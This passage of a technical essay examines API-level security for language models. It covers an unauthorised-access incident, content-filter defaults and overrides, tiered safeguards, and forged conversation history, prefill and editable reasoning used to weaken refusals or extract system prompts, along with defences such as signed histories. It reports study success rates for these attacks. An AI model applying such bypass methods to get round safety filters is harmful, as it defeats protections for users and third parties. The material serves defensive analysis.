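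The claim that somebody gained access seems well supported, because Bloomberg saw a demonstration. How they did it is less certain. Bloomberg's wording suggests that its source was the contract worker, who would know what happened but also had reason to make it sound harmless. According to this source, the group tried to avoid detection by using Mythos to build simple websites and sending it no cybersecurity prompts. If so, the group knew it wasn't supposed to have access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that two weeks of regular use had not triggered an alert.

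Later reports differ from Bloomberg's on some details. The Next Web says the group guessed a URL, but Bloomberg's "online location" could also mean a model name in a field or a deployment identifier. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the worker opened the model to colleagues, whereas Bloomberg describes members of an online forum. A blog post by Kyars (2026) suggests that the vendor's environment accepted the guessed route because it arrived with the contractor's access, which is plausible but inferred from public reports. Techopedia cites unnamed people who said the activity took place on an external development platform, not Anthropic's production API.

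Anthropic has apparently not published the result of its investigation. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) concerns other incidents, in which its models got into real computer systems during security tests. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the filing warns of unauthorised access by outsiders and insiders, but that general warning doesn't establish what happened in April.

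### The check that would have made the guess useless

If Bloomberg's account is right, the missing check was what OWASP would call object-level authorisation. A server should have checked whether the person making the request was allowed to use the requested model, and refused if not. A correct guess would then have produced the same refusal as a wrong one. An allowlist of fields would not have helped, because a request for Mythos could have had the same fields as a request for a model the contractor was supposed to evaluate.

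The group had to guess where Mythos was, which suggests that the contractor didn't simply share authorized access to it, although that is possible. Bloomberg's source also claimed access to many other unreleased Anthropic models. This would fit an environment in which permission to evaluate some models gave access to every model within reach, and an anonymous Slashdot commenter inferred much the same. Neither the source's claim nor the commenter's inference has been publicly confirmed.

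Who should have performed the check depends on the credentials. If each worker had a separate credential that Anthropic recognised, Anthropic's servers could have refused the request. But the vendor may have sent all its workers' requests under one shared credential. If that credential covered Mythos, Anthropic's servers would have received a valid request from an entitled customer, and only the vendor could have told its workers apart. The travel agency is in the same position with visitors to its website.

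A provider can depend less on its vendors by issuing a separate credential for each evaluation project, limited to the models that project needs. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), Summer Fowler, a member of the advisory firm's faculty, similarly recommends separating vendors strictly, giving them short-lived credentials and logging which model each person used and why. The logs would have been especially useful here, since an evaluator's account using a model outside its assignment is suspicious even if it only uses the model to build websites.

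The Next Web calls the incident a vendor security failure as much as a failure of model governance. That may be fair, but nobody outside the investigation can divide the blame without knowing which credentials the vendor held and what Anthropic had allowed those credentials to access.

Even a perfect authorisation check would not keep a widely shared model secret, because it stops an outsider who guesses the model's name but not an authorised employee who lets a friend use the account. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, said that thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable.

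### Telling a curiosity from a vulnerability

An undocumented function, however strange it looks, is a vulnerability only if it lets callers do something their accounts do not entitle them to do. For instance, a caller who sets the maximum answer length to zero on Anthropic's API gets no answer. Someone who found this by accident might report a bug, but Anthropic documents it as a way to load a prompt into the cache before it is needed. Anthropic's list of beta headers also still includes the 2024 name for prompt caching, but that header may no longer change anything because caching has since become an established feature.

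Other functions work, but the provider doesn't promise to support them. If the travel agency builds its chat window around a leftover field and the provider deletes the field, the window may stop working, which is a maintenance problem for the agency but doesn't harm anyone's security.

Leaked model names are harder to classify. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls that, before the April incident, Fortune had learned of Mythos from details in a publicly accessible database. That exposed Anthropic's plans but did not let anyone use the model. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* describes an internal OpenAI menu that briefly went live and showed outside developers the names of several unreleased models, including GPT-5.5. The article also claims that some developers tested the unreleased flagship model before the access disappeared. That would be a failure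 of authorisation, even if brief and harmless, whereas a leak of the names alone would only be embarrassing. The story is unconfirmed, and the outlet is not a strong source.

A server may accept a field without an error and then ignore it, as the invented example showed, yet people who report hidden features often treat the lack of an error as evidence. A better test is to send the same request many times with the field and many times without it, because a model's answers vary even when the request stays the same. If the filter blocks 30 requests in 100 without the field and 28 with it, the difference is probably chance. If it blocks only 2 with the field, the field is almost certainly having an effect. Asking the model which settings are active proves little, since its answer can be false.

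### Would publishing every parameter help?

If hidden functions cause trouble, perhaps providers should publish all of them. The idea has a precedent in Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should remain secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Publishing would also require providers to identify each field, decide who may use it and document what it does. Outside researchers could then check whether the servers follow the published rules, and honest developers would stop building on leftover functions.

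But publication doesn't add a check, so the provider has to add any missing check before it publishes. If the server in the invented example still forwards "observe only", documenting the field shows every customer how to turn off the filter. Publishing also has commercial drawbacks, because customers expect a documented field to keep working and a list of model names reveals future products.

The argument is strongest for fields that customers can reach. A provider should document those fields or block access to them, and keep a complete internal list of the rest. It has much less reason to publish a setting that only its own engineers can use, because outsiders can't exploit or test it. If every request to Mythos had been checked for the person's right to use the model, Anthropic could have published the model's location without letting the group in.

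## Safety settings that the caller can influence

An account that is allowed to use a model is often also allowed to change some of the safety settings around it. Several large services provide a documented field for this, so the caller does not have to guess a field name or find a leftover endpoint. Whether this is a weakness depends on who controls the setting and what the server does when it is missing.

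The provider fixes some safety settings for everyone, and callers can't weaken or omit them because no request field controls them. Other settings belong to a customer's account or to a deployment, which is a copy of a model that the customer has set up and named. Only people with an administrative role can weaken these, and the provider's default applies if nobody has configured them. The remaining settings are sent with each request. Anyone who can edit the request can weaken them, including someone with a stolen API key. A request that omits a setting gets the default, so if the default is lax, deleting a strict setting has the same effect as sending a lax one.

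### Defaults and approvals on three services

Azure OpenAI keeps its filter settings mainly in the deployment, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. Google's Gemini API takes them from the request, according to Google's *Safety settings*. Amazon Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that sells many companies' models, lets each customer design its own filters. AWS calls a named set of these filters a guardrail, and the request specifies which guardrail to apply.

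| | Azure OpenAI | Gemini API | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter if the request leaves the setting out | The deployment's filter, which by default blocks medium and high severity | Adjustable filters off for Gemini 2.5 and later models | No customer guardrail, unless an administrator enforces one |
| What the customer can relax alone | The threshold, until the filter blocks only high severity | Every adjustable category | The whole guardrail |
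| Whose approval it takes to turn the filter off | Microsoft's | Nobody's | The customer's own administrator's, if access rules require a guardrail |

Azure's filter covers violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm in both prompts and answers. Customers need approval to turn it off. In December 2025, only "managed customers" could apply, and Microsoft was not accepting new ones. The separate jailbreak detector is on by default, but any customer can switch it off.

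In an Azure request, the caller can also name a different filter configuration, which replaces the deployment's for that one call. Microsoft returns an error if the configuration does not exist, so the caller can choose only among those an administrator has already created. Suppose a publisher runs a homework helper for children and an editing tool for crime novelists, and relaxes the violence filter for the novelists. If both tools share one Azure resource, someone could name the novelists' filter in a request to the homework helper. Separate resources with separate keys should prevent this. The publisher's server should also set the configuration name itself and discard any value from a browser.

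Gemini's adjustable filters are off by default because Google considers the models safe enough by themselves for most uses. Even with the filters off, refusal training still applies, as do built-in protections that no developer can disable. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms these built-in protections cover. But a developer who wants stricter filtering has to set it in every request. If the travel agency's web page assembles the request in the visitor's browser, the visitor can remove the agency's stricter thresholds and return the filters to Off.

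Companies can also use Gemini models through Google Cloud, where the documentation gives conflicting default filter settings. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists Off as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but the instructions for one request format still list blocking at medium and above. A developer who relied on those instructions would wrongly expect the filter to be on by default. Developers can avoid this problem by specifying every threshold in their requests.

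Google Cloud restricts access to one safety setting, which removes automated blocking but still returns the filter's scores. The Off setting also removes the blocking but returns no scores, and it is available to everyone. Google does not explain why only the first setting is restricted, and the restriction may be older than the Off setting.

The thresholds also measure different things, so a company can't copy its settings from one service to another. Azure ranks content by severity, while the Gemini API ranks it by the probability that it is unsafe. Google warns that content with a low probability of being unsafe may still be severe. In one of Google's examples, an answer scores 0.95 for the probability that it is dangerous content but only 0.43 for severity. A filter that blocks answers with high probability scores would stop it, but one that blocks only those with high severity scores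 would not. Google Cloud's API uses both scores by default, but its web console uses only probability.

On Bedrock, the danger is that a request names no guardrail. AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* (2026), a draft reference for streaming requests on its European Sovereign Cloud, lists the guardrail identifier as optional. Datadog, a monitoring and security company, warns in *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* that callers can bypass guardrails unless the customer's access policy requires them.

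### Forcing a guardrail on every request

Amazon Bedrock offers the clearest way for a company to apply the same guardrail to all its teams, whatever each developer puts in a request. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) describes an access rule, added in March 2025, that rejects any request that does not use the guardrail the administrator has specified. This stops careless or dishonest callers from avoiding the guardrail, but developers still have to name the right one in their requests.

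Since April 2026 an administrator has also been able to attach a guardrail that the service automatically applies to every model call across all of an organisation's accounts. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) adds that when several guardrails apply, Bedrock enforces their union. A caller can therefore add restrictions but can't remove any. If the publisher's company-wide guardrail blocks medium-severity violence and a request names one that blocks only high severity, medium-severity text stays blocked. On Azure, the filter named in the request would replace the stricter one.

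However, AWS lets administrators apply the enforced guardrail to all or only part of the system instructions and the input, so it may not check every word of a request. Checking only part saves work if the company trusts its own instructions, but it leaves a gap if a caller can put text in the unchecked part. Availability also varies. The April release covered AWS's commercial and GovCloud regions, whereas AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), written for its European Sovereign Cloud in January, described the feature as a preview.

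Azure administrators can set minimum guardrails for a subscription or a group of resources and exempt particular deployments. In the process Microsoft describes, the service then scans the deployments and reports those that fall short, and an administrator corrects their settings by hand. In Microsoft's March 2026 list of policies, the two content-filter policies, both previews, had only "Audit" and "Disabled" as effects, so they could report a weak filter but not block its use. A scan may also miss a weaker filter named in a single request, because the deployment itself hasn't changed. Microsoft doesn't say in its guide to guardrails whether an administrator can forbid that override.

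On Azure, Microsoft sets a minimum level of filtering that ordinary customers can't go below, but it gives a customer's administrator less power than AWS does to impose a stricter one. On Bedrock, AWS leaves it to the customer to set the minimum, then enforces it more firmly. Google's guides don't describe a comparable administrator control for Gemini's adjustable filters. A company can instead send all its traffic through its own server, which sets the thresholds, but this only works if its developers have no other credential for reaching the model.

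### When the filter fails

A filter can break down or respond too slowly. The service must then either return the answer unchecked (failing open) or withhold it (failing closed).

Azure's content filter fails open: according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request still completes if the filter is down or can't finish in time. The response then includes an error marker showing that the filter did not run, which Microsoft advises developers to check for. If the filter were unavailable for 0.1 percent of requests, an application receiving a million requests a day would get 1,000 unfiltered answers a day.

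The travel agency would probably accept unfiltered answers, since a missing answer about Lisbon is worse for it. The publisher should have its homework helper withhold such answers until it has checked them some other way. This works only while the publisher's own server handles the response. A thief calling Azure directly can ignore the marker, so it helps honest developers but does not stop a malicious caller.

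Bedrock's enforcement fails closed in at least one case. If an administrator enters the wrong identifier for the enforced guardrail, the guardrail doesn't run, but the accounts can't use the models either. That mistake is hard to miss, whereas a developer who never checks for Azure's marker may not know that anything went wrong.

### Filtering an answer while it streams

A buffered filter checks each piece of a streamed answer before releasing it. An asynchronous filter releases the text immediately, checks it in the background and stops the stream if it finds a violation.

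Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second and an asynchronous filter reports two seconds late. Before the filter can stop the stream, another 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, reach the caller. The number of extra tokens is the model's speed multiplied by the filter's delay, so with the same filter, a model twice as fast would send 400.

A buffered filter checks each piece of output before the user sees it, which adds a delay. If the service collects 50 tokens before each check, the first piece takes half a second to fill. Microsoft estimates that its guardrails add 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run, so the user would see the first words after about 0.6 seconds. Later pieces would arrive about every half second, because the model can write the next piece while the filter checks the last. Smaller pieces would arrive sooner but give the filter less context. The service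 also can't recall a harmless-looking piece it has already sent if later text makes that piece harmful.

Azure and Bedrock both buffer by default. Microsoft's *Content streaming* promises that Azure's asynchronous filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of where it occurs, which is roughly 250 tokens, or two and a half seconds of text at 100 tokens a second. When Microsoft introduced the feature in November 2023, it required customers to apply for approval because users might see harmful text. Any customer can now turn it on, but only in a deployment's filter configuration.

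On Bedrock, the caller chooses in the request whether a guardrail scans streamed text before it is sent (buffered mode) or while it is being sent (asynchronous mode). AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that in asynchronous mode, the response may contain inappropriate text until the scan finishes, and that this mode can't mask sensitive information. A customer who relies on a guardrail to hide phone numbers therefore needs buffered mode. An administrator who enforces a guardrail should also test whether a request can still switch the mode.

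Microsoft suggests deleting the text from the screen afterwards. This works well for an internal writing assistant, whose users have no reason to keep an offensive sentence, but not against a caller who wants the text. Even 200 tokens of dangerous instructions may do harm, so a provider should use buffering where that is the risk, even though answers arrive more slowly.

### Adjustable filters and fixed minimums

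A filter can block legitimate work because it has little information about the person using it. *Azure AI Foundry Agent* (JDA, 2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a forensic engineering firm whose assistant searched records of workplace accidents. According to the post, searches for forklift cases failed because the violence filter reacted to factual descriptions of injuries. This is one customer's account of one filter, but it is plausible. The firm's work concerns injuries, so it may trigger the filter every day, far more often than a travel agency would.

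Some legitimate uses need looser filters than the default. A clinician may need an exact record of what a patient said about self-harm, and a summary that leaves it out could be dangerous. Moderators need a model to classify abuse, which it can't do if a filter blocks abusive prompts. A security researcher may need working attack code to test whether a fix works. Adjustable filters also let a company be stricter than the default, as a publisher would want to be when its users are children.

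The first argument for fixed minimum safety settings is that they protect people outside the contract. A customer can accept the risk of offensive text in its own office, but it can't accept the risk of a weapon for people whom that weapon might kill. The provider also can't check the purpose of every request, because someone who falsely claims to be a researcher sends the same fields as a real one. Finally, a minimum built into the service still applies when an administrator makes a mistake or a thief has the key, whereas anyone who controls the account can change an adjustable setting.

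Fixed rules also have a drawback, because customers cannot correct the errors those rules make. This matters little for sexual images of children, which no ordinary application needs to produce, but much more when the same answer has common legitimate uses. Cybersecurity is the clearest example. If a provider fixes a strict minimum, it blocks defenders along with attackers, and if it leaves the setting open, anyone can relax it. This problem has led providers to sort their customers into tiers.

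### The same model with fewer restrictions

Under tiered safeguards, approved users get the same model as everyone else but with fewer restrictions. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic offered approved users Claude Mythos 5.1, a less restricted version of Claude Fable 5.1.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in the same month. According to the company's announcement, the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI plans to offer less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would initially have access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

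When safeguards vary by account tier, a fault in the entitlement check removes a safeguard. The caller doesn't need a clever prompt, because the service is behaving as it should for an approved user. If every account had the same safeguards, the fault might give a caller a more expensive model for free, but the model would still refuse what it refused before. With tiers, the code that looks up an account's permissions therefore needs the same testing as the filter it can relax.

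As with any entitlement, the server has to take the account's tier from its own records, not from the request. If the lookup fails, it should serve the restricted version. Some approved users will then lose an hour's work, which seems acceptable.

Withdrawing approval also has to take effect quickly. If a gateway stores each account's tier for an hour to save time, an account sending one request a second could make up to 3,600 more requests after the provider had withdrawn its approval. Checking the records every minute would reduce that to 60.

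A correct lookup can still give the wrong person relaxed safeguards. Anyone who steals a key gets its owner's tier, and identity checks on trusted users establish only who received the access. Even without theft, if an approved security firm uses its credential for a public chat window, every visitor gets the relaxed safeguards. A separate credential for each project, as with outside evaluators, would keep the firm's other applications on the ordinary tier.

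Tiers also favour large organisations, which can more easily prove who they are and what they do. An independent researcher may find just as many vulnerabilities but have no security department to vouch for the work. This does some harm, but less than giving every caller the relaxed version or denying it to every defender.

### Fine-tuning endpoints

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The customer uploads the examples to a separate endpoint, and the provider's servers adjust a copy of the model's weights. Fine-tuning is therefore one of the few ways a customer can use API requests to change the refusal behavior the model learned in training.

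Training on harmful examples can teach the model to answer requests it used to refuse. Harmless examples can also weaken refusals, for instance if the model complies immediately in all of them. Providers therefore screen the training data and test the resulting model. The tests are needed because screening alone would miss examples that look innocent individually but together weaken refusals. Screening also avoids training on data that the provider could have rejected at the start. Training does not affect a content filter outside the model, but the filter only helps if the service sends the customised model's prompts and answers through it.

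## Conversation history supplied by the caller

Chat APIs are stateless, so the caller sends the conversation history with each request. A caller who can't change a safety setting may still be able to change the conversation the model reads. The caller can add an answer the model never gave, or instructions that appear to come from the website's owner.

### Why a model can't recognise its own messages

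Suppose the travel agency's model tells a visitor that a day tour of Lisbon costs €90. The visitor changes the price in that answer to €9 before sending the next question. The model receives only the text in the request, and the sentence reads just as naturally with the lower price.

A cruder forgery might stand out, because the model would give unusually low probabilities to the tokens of an answer in an unfamiliar style. However, a caller can copy the style of real answers. Legitimate histories can also look odd, because developers shorten old answers or switch models mid-conversation. An odd style is therefore a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove forgery.

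Role labels alone can't establish who wrote a message. Providers train models to give system messages more weight than user messages or tool results, a scheme called the instruction hierarchy. But the chat template takes each message's role from the request, so a system label shows that the agency wrote the instructions only if the agency's server sets the role. If the visitor's browser sets it, the visitor can label their own text as a system message.

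### Chatbot plugins that trusted the browser

In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) found this fault in plugins that small businesses use to add chatbots to their websites. They studied 17 plugins, seven for the WordPress publishing system and ten for any website. A web crawl from August 2024 contained 10,417 sites with one of these plugins. The researchers installed each plugin on a test site, connected it to an OpenAI model and inspected the traffic between the browser and the server.

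Eight plugins kept the conversation in the visitor's browser and sent it with every question, and nothing checked that it was unchanged. Seven accepted forged messages in both the system and assistant roles, and the eighth accepted them only in the assistant role. The eight plugins served about 8,000 sites, but not all of them had a working chatbot. The researchers visited 200 sites from their full list and found working chatbots on 125. At that rate, about 5,000 of the 8,000 sites would have had one.

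None of the eight plugins showed any sign of forged messages in the site owner's dashboard. An owner who read the logs would have seen ordinary questions followed by inexplicable answers. One of the plugins, used on more than 130 sites, also contacted OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser, which exposed the owner's API key. A visitor with the key could send requests without the owner's instructions.

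The researchers then tried to extract the system instructions of 300 randomly chosen live chatbots that used the most popular plugin. Just asking for the instructions worked on 1 percent of the chatbots, a forged system message on 56 percent, and a forged assistant message on 55 percent. At least one approach worked on 219 of the 300. The researchers couldn't see the real instructions, so they counted an answer as a success if at least three of its sentences looked like instructions. The models may have invented some of those sentences. The leaks probably did little harm in themselves, since 76 percent of the extracted instructions were minor variations on default templates.

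### How much the forged roles helped

In a controlled comparison, Kaya and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as a simulated sales assistant for a water-bottle company. They tried to make the assistant reveal its instructions, write unrelated code, and use a notification tool to post an attacker's link in a company-wide chat channel. They placed each attack in a forged system message, a forged assistant message or an ordinary user message. They also tried three versions of the assistant's instructions, from loose to strict, and repeated every combination ten times.

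Only the five OpenAI models accepted extra system messages, so their results allow the fairest comparison. The ranges in the table cover the three versions of the instructions.

| Attack on OpenAI models | Success with a forged system message | With a forged assistant message | With an ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the instructions | 54–60% | 26–34% | 0–12% |
| Write unrelated code | 24–98% | 0–52% | 0% |
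| Post the attacker's link | 30–60% | 4–36% | 0–2% |

Stricter instructions helped against the coding attack. With a forged system message, it succeeded in 98 percent of runs under the loose instructions, 62 percent when the instructions limited the assistant to its job, and 24 percent when they also specifically forbade coding. The same changes did not stop the notification attack, whose success rate with a forged system message rose from 30 to 60 percent. The tool had its own instructions, which the researchers had not tightened.

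The study's main finding is that forging made attacks three to eight times as effective, but the increase depends heavily on the model and the attack. All three Google models posted the attacker's link in every run when the attack came in an ordinary user message, so an attacker would have no need to forge anything. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better, but the plugins would still let a visitor write in the owner's name.

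A website's server can also attach the wrong role itself. Fifteen of the plugins could collect text from the website, including customer reviews, for the chatbot to use, and seven plugins passed this text to the model as system messages. A stranger's review would then have the same authority as the owner's instructions. In the study's tests, attacks hidden in collected text succeeded least often when the text had the tool role.

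The researchers reported the forged-history fault to all eight developers in October 2024. By December, the developer of the most popular plugin had moved the conversation to its own server. Another developer added a warning to the logs but left the fault in place because "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". The others had not fixed it when the researchers wrote up their results. By the study's counts, the seven unrepaired plugins were on about 5,700 sites in April 2025.

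### When editing a conversation is legitimate

The developer who kept the fault had a point, because many edits to a conversation are useful. An application's developer may summarise old messages to save money, remove a customer's phone number, or write a few sample answers to show the model the right format. Since the developer also wrote the application's instructions, these edits don't override anyone else's.

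The plugin fault let a visitor override the website owner. A plugin can prevent this and still support editing if visitors' browsers can submit only a new question and the owner's software edits conversations on the server.

A developer can also use edited history against the provider, for example by inventing earlier answers in which the model complied with harmful requests. The provider can't reject every edited history, because that would also block legitimate uses such as summaries and sample answers. It has to rely more on refusal training, content filters and account monitoring to guard against dishonest developers.

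### Writing the beginning of the answer

Prefill gives the caller even more influence than a forged history, because the caller writes the beginning of the model's next answer. An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended it for ordinary purposes, including skipping introductions, keeping a character consistent in role-play and producing machine-readable data such as JSON. Prefilling a single opening brace makes the model start the data at once, without a polite sentence that the program reading it might fail to parse.

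Prefill can weaken refusals for the same reason that it helps with formatting. A model computes each token's probability from all the text before it, and a refusal usually starts in the first few words. Suppose a model begins to comply with a harmful request 1 percent of the time and, once it has begun, continues 80 percent of the time. Without prefill, it would give a harmful answer in 0.8 percent of attempts. If the caller supplies a compliant beginning, the figure could rise to 80 percent with no change to the model's weights.

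Anthropic has withdrawn prefill from Claude 4.6 and later models and from Claude Mythos Preview, where it now causes an error. In October 2026, Anthropic warned in its *Claude Platform release notes* that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 could fail on the new Haiku 5.5 for this and other reasons. Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained the withdrawal. Safety is a plausible motive, but prefill also fits badly with models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

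Anthropic recommends replacing prefill with structured outputs, which hold the whole answer to a specified format, or with instructions in the system prompt. Structured outputs are arguably better than prefill for producing data, because prefill fixes only the start of the answer. Classmethod's *I tried two patterns of Structured outputs with the Claude API* (2026) was going to compare them with prefill too, until its writer found that the latest models no longer supported it.

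Developers lost exact control over the opening words of ordinary prose. They can tell a model to stay in character or skip the introduction, but these instructions may not work. They also lost an easy way to resume an answer that the length limit had cut off mid-sentence.

The withdrawal also affected programs whose conversations happened to end with a message from the model. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes silent failures and malformed requests in Agno, a framework for building AI agents. The framework now adds a user message to the end of such conversations to make the request valid, but the model then replies to that message instead of continuing its own.

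The error applies only to the last message in a request. A caller can still insert complete, invented answers earlier in the conversation, so withdrawing prefill prevents only one kind of forgery.

### Editable reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Some APIs return this reasoning in a separate field and accept it back, and some of these let the caller edit it. The caller can then forge both an answer and the reasoning that seems to have led to it.

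In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) planned 1,800 test cases on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, using harmful requests with and without forged openings and forged reasoning. The share of cases that produced a harmful answer ranged from near zero to 99 percent, depending on the model and the forgery. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted throughout.

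### Keeping the conversation on the server

The simplest defence against forged history is for the server to store the conversation and accept only the next message. Kaya and colleagues recommend this to plugin developers, who can store the messages themselves or use a provider's feature, such as OpenAI's Threads. In November 2026 Anthropic introduced a similar feature in beta, message threads, which expire five minutes after their last request. Anthropic presents the feature as a way to send smaller requests and get faster answers, and doesn't claim that it prevents forgery.

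A server that stores conversations must confirm that a conversation belongs to the person who wants to continue it, and it must record the model's actual answers. If a service lets a caller start a stored conversation by uploading a history, that history may already contain forgeries. The business must also protect its visitors' messages, some of which are private, and delete them when it no longer needs them.

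### Signing a conversation

A server that doesn't store conversations can sign them instead, as Kaya and colleagues also suggest. Suppose the agency's server has a secret key, K. After each exchange, it computes a tag for the conversation with a message authentication code (MAC), a function that turns a key and some data into a short string. Anyone with K can recompute the tag, but producing the right tag for altered data is practically impossible without K. A 128-bit tag has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values.

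Let Q₁ and A₁ be the first question and answer, Q₂ and A₂ the second, and so on. The server computes:

T₁ = MAC(K, c, 1, Q₁, A₁)

T₂ = MAC(K, c, 2, Q₂, A₂, T₁)

Here c identifies the conversation, and the server takes c from its own record of the visitor's session. Each tag after T₁ includes the previous one, so it depends on the whole conversation up to that point. The server must also mark where each item begins and ends. Otherwise a visitor might be able to move words from a question into an answer without changing the tag.

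The server sends each tag to the browser with the answer. The browser returns the conversation and its latest tag with the next question. The server recomputes the tags from the beginning and rejects the request if the last one doesn't match the tag the browser returned.

In the first exchange, the visitor asks the price of the tour and the model answers €90. In the second, the visitor asks for a discount and the model refuses. If the visitor changes €90 to €9, the server computes a different T₁, and therefore a different T₂, and rejects the request. The server also rejects the request if the visitor deletes the first exchange and keeps the second, because T₂ includes the number 2 and the missing T₁.

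However, the visitor can delete the latest exchange. The browser still has T₁, a genuine tag for the conversation before the visitor asked for a discount. The visitor can send the first exchange with T₁, and the refusal disappears from the history. This is a replay attack, in which the data are authentic but out of date.

To prevent replay, the server has to remember something about each conversation. It could store the latest tag, accept only that one, and replace it as soon as a request uses it, so that two simultaneous requests can't both succeed. At 16 bytes per tag, a million conversations would need 16 megabytes, far less than their text would. But the server would also block a visitor who goes back to rephrase a question, as many chat products allow.

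The table compares this scheme with a simpler one, in which the server signs each exchange separately and leaves out c, the number and the previous tag.

| What the visitor does | Separate tags | Linked tags | Linked tags, with the latest stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes an answer | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Deletes an early exchange but keeps later ones | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
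| Adds an exchange from another conversation | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Deletes the latest exchange | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Makes a false claim in the new question | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

A signature shows that the text hasn't changed since the server signed it, but the text may still be false or harmful. The visitor can use the new question to claim that the model promised the tour for €9, or to include an entire fake conversation, as Wei and colleagues did. If the visitor talks the model into offering the tour for €9, the server signs the offer like any other answer. The signature also doesn't hide the text from anyone who can see the request.

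Signing the history with K offers no protection against anyone who holds K. The agency can sign any history, so a provider that wants to check the agency's requests needs its own key.

### Signed and encrypted reasoning

Anthropic uses signatures of this kind to protect its models' reasoning. The API returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the caller can't read but sends back with the next request. On its newer models, Anthropic uses each block's signature to check that the system instructions, the tools and all earlier messages are the same as when the model produced the block. If they aren't, the API returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, removes the affected reasoning and continues.

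A developer can add new messages or change the maximum answer length without invalidating the reasoning, but editing or deleting an earlier message invalidates it. Each reasoning block also records the one before it, so the developer can remove blocks from the beginning of the history, but removing one from the middle invalidates every later block. A linked image can also cause a mismatch if the picture changes but its address stays the same.

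Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the main purpose is to prevent unauthorised distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output. A caller could edit the conversation before an encrypted block to get the model to print its reasoning in readable form. On some models, Anthropic also ties the reasoning to the account that received it, so that distillers can't easily move it to a new account after a ban.

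The history check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. On Fable 5.1 and three smaller or cheaper models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August. If a caller uses Fable 5.1 through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, whether the check applies depends on which provider serves the request.

None of this stops a caller from forging the model's earlier answers, because a history without reasoning blocks has no signature for the API to check. Anthropic needs to allow such histories so that developers can replace a long conversation with a summary. Since September 2026, a beta feature has also let the API write and sign the summary itself, so that it can verify the summary's origin when the caller sends it back.

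### Refusing roles the caller may not use

A server can reject messages in any role the caller has no right to use. On the agency's website, the browser should be able to send one user message and nothing else. Rejecting only system messages wouldn't be enough, because forged assistant messages extracted instructions from live chatbots almost as often.

A provider can't apply the same rule to its API, since developers have good reasons to send both system and assistant messages. Differences between APIs accidentally protected some careless websites. At the time of the plugin study, Anthropic and Google models accepted only one set of system instructions, separate from the messages, so a forged system message usually caused an error.

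By July 2026, Anthropic had begun accepting system messages within the conversation on several Claude models, which lets developers add instructions without editing earlier text. A website that forwards whatever the browser sends can therefore no longer rely on an API error to block system messages sent to those models.

### Training and detection

Training can help when the server can't tell a forged opening from a real one. In most refusal training examples, the model refuses from the first word, so it gets little practice at stopping after an answer has begun. Developers can add examples in which the answer starts to comply, then breaks off and refuses. In the earlier invented example, this might reduce the chance that a harmful prefill succeeds from 80 percent to 5 percent.

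Claude Haiku 4.5's resistance suggests that large improvements are possible, although the test doesn't show which part of its training was responsible. Too much training for resistance might make a model abandon legitimate answers, such as a security lesson that begins by describing an attack.

Models may also learn to detect altered conversation history. Brůna and colleagues cite research that found this ability inconsistent and shallow across models, but emerging in recent Claude models. A model that usually detects alterations could flag suspicious conversations for the provider, but it shouldn't replace an exact check where the server can do one.

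*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) compared several kinds of defence in 3,249 test sessions with models from three families. Exact checks of stored history caught all 126 alterations on each model with no false alarms, as expected, because any change to the text changes its cryptographic fingerprint. Filters that looked for suspicious patterns flagged 35 to 50 percent of harmless sessions.

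All the defences in the study missed attacks that split a false claim across several pieces of text, each harmless by itself. Every message in such a conversation can be genuine, so an exact check would find nothing wrong. To catch the attack, the provider would have to assess the conversation as a whole.

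## What probabilities and decoding controls reveal

Besides forged histories and relaxed filters, a request can contain decoding controls, which affect how the inference engine picks each token. Some services also return the probabilities behind each choice. Developers mostly use these features to make answers more predictable or to measure a model's confidence. In 2024, however, researchers used them to copy one layer of weights from each of two OpenAI models for less than $20 in total. Providers have since withdrawn many of the controls, although the reasons they give have little to do with security.

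### From scores to tokens

At each step, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The engine converts the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and the vocabulary has V tokens, the token's probability is:

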